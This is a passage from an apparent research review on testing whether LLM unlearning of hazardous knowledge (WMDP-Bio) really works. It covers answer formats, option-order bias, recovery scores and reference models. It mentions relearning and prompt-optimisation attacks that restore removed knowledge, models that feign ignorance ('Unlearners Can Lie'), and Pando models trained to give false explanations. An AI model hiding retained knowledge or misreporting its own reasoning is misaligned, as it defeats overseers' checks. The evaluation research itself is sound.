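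O'Brien's filtered models are a better test of injection, because they never learned most of the material. Optimised prompts mostly failed on them, especially when the test didn't show the answer options, so such prompts don't routinely supply the answers. The team also tried a more powerful intervention, altering the prompt's activations directly with a change fitted to 32 held-out questions. This was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options. The team suspects that the models picked up general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

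### Three ways to score an answer

One WMDP-Bio question asks which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, and offers pigs, goats, rats and mice. Researchers can score a model's answer in three ways:

- **By letter.** The prompt shows the question and the options. The scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest.
- **By answer text.** The prompt shows only the question. The scorer compares how probable the model finds each answer's wording.
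- **By free generation.** The model writes a reply, and the scorer checks whether it gives the right answer.

For the answer text, Feng and colleagues use the average log probability per token:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a \mid q)$$

where q is the question, a is an answer and |a| is its length in tokens. Without the division, long answers would nearly always lose. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.1 and each token of a four-token answer has a probability of 0.2. The long answer's total probability is only 0.0016, but its average log probability is −1.6, compared with −2.3 for the short one, so it wins.

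Each method can go wrong. Letter scoring always selects an answer, even if the model would almost never write any of the four letters. Text scoring can favour an answer because it is a common phrase. Scoring free generation counts refusals and broken text as ignorance.

The choice of answer format can decide whether a model appears to have kept its knowledge. With an optimised prefix, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP-Bio when the model answered by letter, but 26.3% when it generated the answer freely. Fine-tuning produced a similar split between letter and text scores, especially after unlearning with NPO. They conclude that the letter score may overstate what the model knows. But the prefix may have restored the model's ability to pick letters without restoring its ability to write out what it knows. How to interpret the 26.3% also depends on whether the model could see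 the options while writing. If it could, guessing would do about as well, but if it couldn't, guessing would score close to zero and 26.3% would be a sign of considerable knowledge.

### Rankings that change with the task

Feng and colleagues also compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, on 100 questions each about biology, chemistry and hacking. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that made the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough. The table compares the success rates with those of the original model.

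| What counts as the right answer | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| The right letter is more probable than the other three | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter is more probable than any other token | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes out the right answer | Lower for biology and hacking | Mostly higher |

NPO thus looks like a weak success, a clear success or a step backwards, depending on the task. A model can fail the second task just because it no longer tends to reply with a letter. The higher rate on the third task doesn't mean that NPO taught the model any biology. The search targets a known answer, so the added text may supply that answer, and NPO may have made the model easier to steer.

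This test adapts a measure of memorisation that compares a text's length with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. A prompt much shorter than the text can't spell it out, so the model must supply the rest. That reasoning doesn't work for a single letter or a word like "rats", because no prompt can be much shorter than the answer.

In a larger comparison first released in 2025, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) tested 12 unlearning methods with multiple-choice questions and written answers. Another model judged whether the right answer followed from each written answer. It did for 70% of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. After unlearning, the rate ranged from 0% for several methods to 38% for ELM, and three different judges gave similar results. The table compares NPO and RMU on two models.

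| Model and method | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, written | MMLU | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% | – |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NPO | 36% | 28% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, RMU | 32% | 34% | 76% | 90% |

On Llama, the two methods look equally good when tested by multiple choice, but NPO looks much more thorough when tested by written answers. Fan and colleagues warn that NPO's low written score partly reflects damage to the model's ability to write. The score may even be too low for lost knowledge alone to explain. In their example, the original model's written answer starts with the letter of an option, so the prompt apparently included the options. A fluent model without the relevant knowledge could then copy an option at random and be right about 25% of the time.

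The same example shows how the same wrong answer can have different causes. Both unlearned models changed their choice from B to D. NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low scores, so its choice of D meant very little. RMU left the scores closer to the original model's but changed their order.

After NPO, Qwen solved none of the maths problems, yet 28% of its written answers on hazardous topics were right. Damage that prevents long calculations may leave short factual answers intact, so a model can fail badly at one kind of writing and still show retained knowledge in another.

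Written answers can also hide knowledge that multiple-choice answers reveal. IDK+AP, a method that trains a model to say "I don't know", scored only 7% on written answers in Fan's comparison. But *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way often refused in writing while still choosing many of the right options. Gu, Du and colleagues also added refusal training to a model already unlearned with RMU. It refused 63% of questions the first time they were asked, but only 26% both the first and second time.

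Fluent text isn't proof of knowledge either. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with NPO about a bacterial secretion system. It wrote gibberish when asked in English and readable sentences when asked in Spanish. The paper reports that the Spanish question revealed the knowledge, but the sentences were about a woman's tumour surgery.

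### Moving the right answer

Liao and colleagues also changed the order of the options. They define a model's unlearning score as 100 minus its accuracy. When they moved the right answers from position A to position D, the score of a model unlearned with GradDiff rose from 76 to 100, which would mean perfect forgetting. But the model itself had not changed. It gave nearly the same output to every question, with a strong preference for A.

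Their other results fit this explanation. Models unlearned with gradient ascent and with GradDiff had identical accuracy on WMDP-Bio (24.04%) and on MMLU (26.89%), as they would if both answered every question with the same letter. If every right answer had been A, a model that always chose A would have scored 100%, and the unlearning would have looked like a complete failure.

They treat this as a reason to replace multiple-choice accuracy with a judge model that rates written replies. But if the right answers were spread evenly over the four positions, a model that always picks one letter would score only 25%. Their judge has a different weakness, because it rewards clear, helpful refusals. It rated their method far above RMU at unlearning hazardous biology, although the model still got 32.7% of the multiple-choice questions right after their method, compared with 31.2% after RMU.

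A preference for one position can also look like an admission of ignorance. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, E, to WMDP-Bio for not knowing the answer, and reports that the original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. On a similar test, Gu and colleagues replaced the text of E with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, and models unlearned with methods like NPO still chose it about as often. When the team shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from guessing. The model had been choosing E because it avoided A to D, regardless of E's text.

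Ordinary models are also sensitive to the order of answer options, so a change after reordering isn't necessarily due to unlearning. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. Rearranging only the options the models had practically ruled out still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of their answers, respectively. Testing the original model with the same reordering would show how much instability existed before unlearning.

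### Answers without questions

Shuffling the options doesn't remove cues in their wording. Question writers tend to put more care and detail into the right answer, and the wrong ones may be implausible or oddly phrased. For example, a question about why birds migrate might have the options "boredom", "habit", "shorter days, which trigger hormonal changes before food becomes scarce", and "none". Most people could pick the right one without seeing the question.

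O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner versions of WMDP-Bio. The first leaves out the 405 questions (32%) that three other language models all answered correctly from the answer options alone, which leaves 868. If those models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

The team's unfiltered model scored about ten points lower on the cleaned set than on the full test, and its strongly filtered model about five points lower. The gap between the two models was 24 points on the discarded questions but only 8.5 on the rest. If the discarded questions needed no biology, filtering biology out of the training data should have affected scores on them least. Many of them probably do test knowledge, because a model that knows the subject can spot the one true statement among four. Using the cues may also take some familiarity with biological terms.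 Cleaning the test therefore removes some of the easier biology questions along with the shortcuts.

After cleaning, a model that relies on a shortcut could even score below chance. Choosing the longest option is right on about 586 of the original questions. If those include all 405 discarded questions, the rule is right on only about 181 of the remaining 868, or 21%.

The second version hides the options from the model and scores each answer by its text. The team removed questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076 questions. The format changed the ranking of the safeguards. On the cleaned multiple-choice set, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores than filtering, but it gave slightly higher scores when the options were hidden.

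The filtered models scored 34–35% on the cleaned multiple-choice questions but about chance when the options were hidden. Much of their excess over 25% therefore probably came from comparing options, not from recalling hazardous biology. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the hidden-option test is harder and could miss partial knowledge. The scorer also still compares four written answers, so a more natural-sounding one can score highest regardless of the question.

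### How much may a test put in?

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearning. Minimal information injection means adding as little new information to the model as possible during a test. Downstream task awareness means testing the ways people will actually use the model. They recommend reporting results for several answer formats side by side, arguing that a model hasn't truly unlearned something it can still produce in another format. This is right if the model really produces the information, but a high multiple-choice score could come from cues in the options.

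They also want researchers to disclose an injection budget, a fixed limit on how much information a test may supply. The unit is hard to choose. They count the bits available to the tester, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how far a score can rise. Supplying the answers to ten WMDP-Bio questions takes 20 bits and adds about 0.6 points to the score of a model that would otherwise guess. The rule about the longest option takes about 75 bits and adds 21 points. A hundred random tokens take 1,500 bits and may add nothing.

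Their other measure is the gain in a never-trained model, as in their experiment with Phi-1.5. This is in the right unit, but a different model might gain more or less from the same prompt. Feng and colleagues call both measures heuristic. Whatever the unit, a budget strict enough to rule out teaching the model may also be too strict to bring out knowledge that unlearning has hidden well.

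## How should a removal test be designed?

An injection budget controls only one side effect. A full design has to deal with every side effect that could produce the same verdict, and researchers should settle most of it before they see any results:

1. State the claim.
2. List the side effects that could mimic it.
3. Choose a control for each.
4. Fix the settings, the score and the threshold in advance.
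5. Try the whole test on cases with a known answer, including some where the target is present and some where it is absent.

### State the claim

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that researchers use one word for several different claims. The paper would reserve "unlearning" for making a model roughly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined set of data. In one example, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove the data's influence. A model that refuses the original problems would pass a test on the forget set. But if the data also made the model better at mathematics in general, their influence remains until that improvement is gone too.

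A test of whether the influence of certain data has been removed should compare the model with one that was never trained on those data. If the claim is that the model can't help with hazardous biology, the test should measure its absolute ability, because a model that never saw the data might also be able to help.

### Choose the controls

The table lists controls from the experiments so far. Few tests need all of them.

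| Control | Side effect it addresses | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several replacements, or a less visible filling | Distribution shift | A few more runs | Flaws that the replacements share; a filling that restores what was removed |
| Training on masked inputs | Distribution shift | Some training | The original model, since this tests a new one |
| A classifier that sees only the masks, or only the answer options | Cue leakage | Low | Whether the tested model used the cue |
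| Removing a random target, matched for size of disturbance | General disruption | Low | Other functions of the real target |
| Fine-tuning on facts unrelated to the test facts | Information injection | A carefully built dataset | Practice with the format, and cues in the wording |
| A never-trained reference | Information injection, cues and practice | Often a whole training run | Repair of damage that unlearning caused |
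| The same reference after unlearning | Repair of damage | One more unlearning run | Differences between the two models before unlearning |
| Questions close to the target that should stay | Collateral damage | A third question set | Damage to subjects nobody tested |
| Removing several parts together | Compensation | Many runs | Combinations nobody tried |

Questions close to the target are easy to leave out of a removal test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) divides the retained material into text from the same field as the forget set and general text from Wikipedia. After RMU, Llama-3.1-8B predicted the general text as well as before, so a test that used only that text would have shown no damage. But the model's perplexity rose about a hundredfold on text from the same field and about ten-thousandfold on the forget set.

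Researchers should also check that the intervention had an effect. For two of the 12 methods that Ataee and Triantafillou applied, the model's perplexity hardly changed on any of the texts, including the forget set. A relearning test on such a model would not measure how well unlearning lasts.

### A corrected recovery score

Suppose researchers fine-tune three models in the same way and give them the same test. In this invented example, the original model scores 66%, the unlearned model scores 58%, and a reference model never trained on the material to be removed scores 41%.

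Dividing the unlearned model's score by the original's gives 58/66, or 88%, as if nearly everything had come back. But a model with nothing left to recover would score 41%, and 41/66 is already 62%. The fairer measure starts from the reference:

$$\text{corrected recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{unlearned}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{reference}}} = \frac{58 - 41}{66 - 41} = \frac{17}{25} = 68\%$$

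The unlearning still looks poor, but a model with nothing left would now get 0% instead of 62%.

The correction assumes that each percentage point represents the same amount of knowledge. This is reasonable in the simple case where a model contains the knowledge to answer a share k of the questions and does as well as the reference on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k) × 41%, so k is 42% for the original model and 29% for the unlearned one, and the ratio is again 68%.

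The choice of scale matters more when scores are near 100%. With scores of 98%, 90% and 50%, the corrected recovery is 40/48, or 83%. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), it is only 56%, because that scale gives much more weight to the step from 90% to 98%. Researchers can also measure effort instead of accuracy. *DETER* (2026) counts how many tokens of medical text a model needs in fine-tuning before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

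The correction also assumes that the reference lacks only the forget set, which isn't quite true of filtered models. If a reference that lacked only the forget set would score 50% instead of 41%, recovery would be 8/16, or 50%. The correction further assumes that fine-tuning affects all three models alike, apart from restoring the removed knowledge. This may not hold even without any damage. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with identical outputs can relearn at different speeds, which can reverse a ranking.

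Subtracting the reference makes the score less biased but noisier. If each model answers 157 questions, as in Deeb and Roger's main experiments, and the errors are independent, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 30% to 106%. With 1,273 questions, the number in WMDP-Bio, it runs from about 55% to 81%. Giving all three models the same questions and analysing the results question by question would usually narrow the interval.

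### Fix the analysis in advance

Reporting the best of many settings inflates a score, as in Deeb and Roger's search, but trying only one setting can be just as misleading. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), relearning with one optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) recovered nothing from any model, and another optimiser ruined every model's general abilities. Yet enough training recovered the knowledge, whichever unlearning method had been used.

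Testers should choose settings on models whose knowledge is not in doubt, then freeze them before testing the model in question. They should decide in advance how much fine-tuning to do, which answer format to use, how to choose the best result, and how much recovery would count as failure. The reference model must go through the same search as the other models.

The threshold should exceed the test's noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran several metrics five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. One metric averaged 0.094, but two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise.

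### Check the test on known models

In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), Dorna, Mekala and colleagues tested metrics for judging unlearning, using Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, presented in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar material without those facts.

A metric is faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that lack it. Dorna and colleagues measure faithfulness as the probability that a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

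They also checked whether a metric's verdict survives further changes, using about 400 unlearned models. For each metric, they left out models that had lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and models that the metric didn't count as unlearned. They then stored the weights less precisely (quantisation), which can bring back suppressed knowledge without teaching any. Separately, they retrained the models on the forget set and compared the gains:

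$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the never-trained model}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\; 1\right)$$

If the never-trained model gains 6 points and the unlearned one gains 30, R is 0.2. The metric probably indicated success too early. The table shows seven of the 12 metrics. The overall score combines the other three with harmonic means, which penalise a low value in any of them.

| Rank | Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
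|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 3= | Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 3= | Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 7 | Best membership inference method | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 8 | Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Worst membership inference method | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

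Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it needs the first two of ten tokens, the score is 0.8. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. The truth ratio compares the probability of a paraphrased right answer with that of a similar wrong one.

None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had been through unlearning. The test therefore shows that a metric can tell whether a model ever learned something, which is easier than telling whether unlearning removed that knowledge or only hid it. The relearning score is meant to detect hidden knowledge, but an unlearned model may also improve quickly because training repairs its damaged answers. A stricter test would add models with deliberately hidden knowledge, like the birthdays that Deeb and Roger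 suppressed in only half of a network's layers.

The ranking may not carry over to other models. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Open-MMUnlearning* with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images. Two measures of word overlap ranked first and second. One of them, a version of ROUGE, scored 0.96 on relearning, whereas ROUGE scored 0.48 in the text experiment.

The same study also shows why a test should include both a model that never learned the facts and one that learned them but didn't go through unlearning. Its combined scores for forgetting were 0.696 and 0.687, respectively. A score that barely separates these two is little use for judging a model in between. Gradient ascent scored highest for robustness, but its score for general usefulness was 0.066, compared with 0.444 for the model that never learned the facts. Chen and colleagues warn that the gradient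 ascent model may look robust partly because it can hardly answer anything.

### Plant a mechanism and look for it

Interpretability researchers have a harder problem, because nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore made 86 small transformers with known circuits. For most of them, they started with a short program and a tool that compiles it into a transformer. The compiled model is unrealistic, since most of its weights are zero, so they trained a more ordinary one to work the same way:

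1. They matched each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one.
2. They copied a component's activation from one input to another in both models, and trained the new model to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. They did the same with components of the new model that had no match, and penalised any change in the output.

The third step prevents components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output, as they did when the step was left out.

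Gupta and colleagues then tried five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others and about as well as the fourth. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not found a clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here. But the models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of how the team trained them. This may have hurt two of the methods ACDC beat, which rely on gradients.

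As with Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, the right circuit depends on what value replaces the ablated activations. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation, components outside it did too. This is because the training allows outside components to contribute a constant, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation preserves.

Later work has used InterpBench to study what kinds of mistakes methods make. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), 72–81% of three methods' errors were missed connections. This suggests that the connections such a method reports are more reliable than its omissions. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) added more models and tasks, but results on small artificial networks may still not carry over to ordinary ones, a concern *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026)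 also raises.

The benchmark in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic successor. It consists of 720 models, fine-tuned from Gemma-2-2B, that each make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given its price, age and eight other details. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of the ten details. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none.

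Another language model then saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. The run without a tool is a sham control because it uses the same examples and predictor. When explanations were false or missing, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3–5 points, while the other tools gave no reliable benefit. When explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. A study without this control could therefore have credited a tool with revealing information that the model would have given when asked. However, the rules are simple, and all the models share one small base model.

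Chanin tested metrics for sparse autoencoders, including two that ablate features, on cases where the right answer was known. He used *SynthSAEBench*, which he and Garriga-Alonso released in 2026, to generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features, so he could build a perfect autoencoder. One ablation metric ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. The other, at its usual setting, had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. It correlated better on features that the autoencoders were too small to track, where a good metric should have found nothing.

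A method should also report nothing when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running it on many networks with random weights and computing

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If 4 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the real one, p is 5/100, or 0.05. With only nine random networks, p can't fall below 0.1. A low p shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation is right, because a trained network could score higher than random ones for some other reason.

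### When there is no reference

Retraining a frontier model without the forget set would cost too much, and the developer may not be able to identify every relevant document. Yoon, Jun and No recommend using the best available substitute and stating how it differs from a retrained model. If the knowledge entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the forget set. Otherwise, the substitute might be two smaller models, one trained with the forget set and one without, or a version of the original model saved before training on the forget set. A saved version has also missed all the later training, so it may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

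Developers can plant known cases in the training data before training a model. *Hubble* (2025) provides pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and in each pair one model was trained with inserted texts and the other without them. Researchers tested three unlearning methods on the largest pair. The goal was for the first model to match the second on the texts to be forgotten while keeping its own performance elsewhere, and none of the methods achieved this.

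A developer could make this comparison without a second training run by inventing 1,000 facts, putting a random half into the training data, and later unlearning that half along with the real target. After the relearning test, the model's answers about the other half show how the same model, with the same damage, performs on facts it never saw. The weakness is that a few planted facts may be easier to remove than knowledge spread over thousands of documents.

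Questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as a fictional author's full name, hardly need a reference score. For questions that allow guessing, researchers can report the corrected recovery for a range of reference scores. In the invented example, the corrected recovery would be 80% if the reference score were 25%, and 50% if the reference score were 50%.

Some weaker claims remain available without any reference:

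- **Some knowledge remains.** One fact that the model couldn't have guessed, and that neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning supplied, is enough to show this.
- **A stated effort recovered little.** The report should give the data, the amount of training and the answer formats. A stronger attempt might recover more.
- **One method resists relearning better than another.** Both must start from the same model and keep its other abilities about equally well, and the result holds only for the settings tested.
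- **The system doesn't disclose the material in response to a stated set of prompts.** This may be all that a developer needs for a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring for a model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tune.
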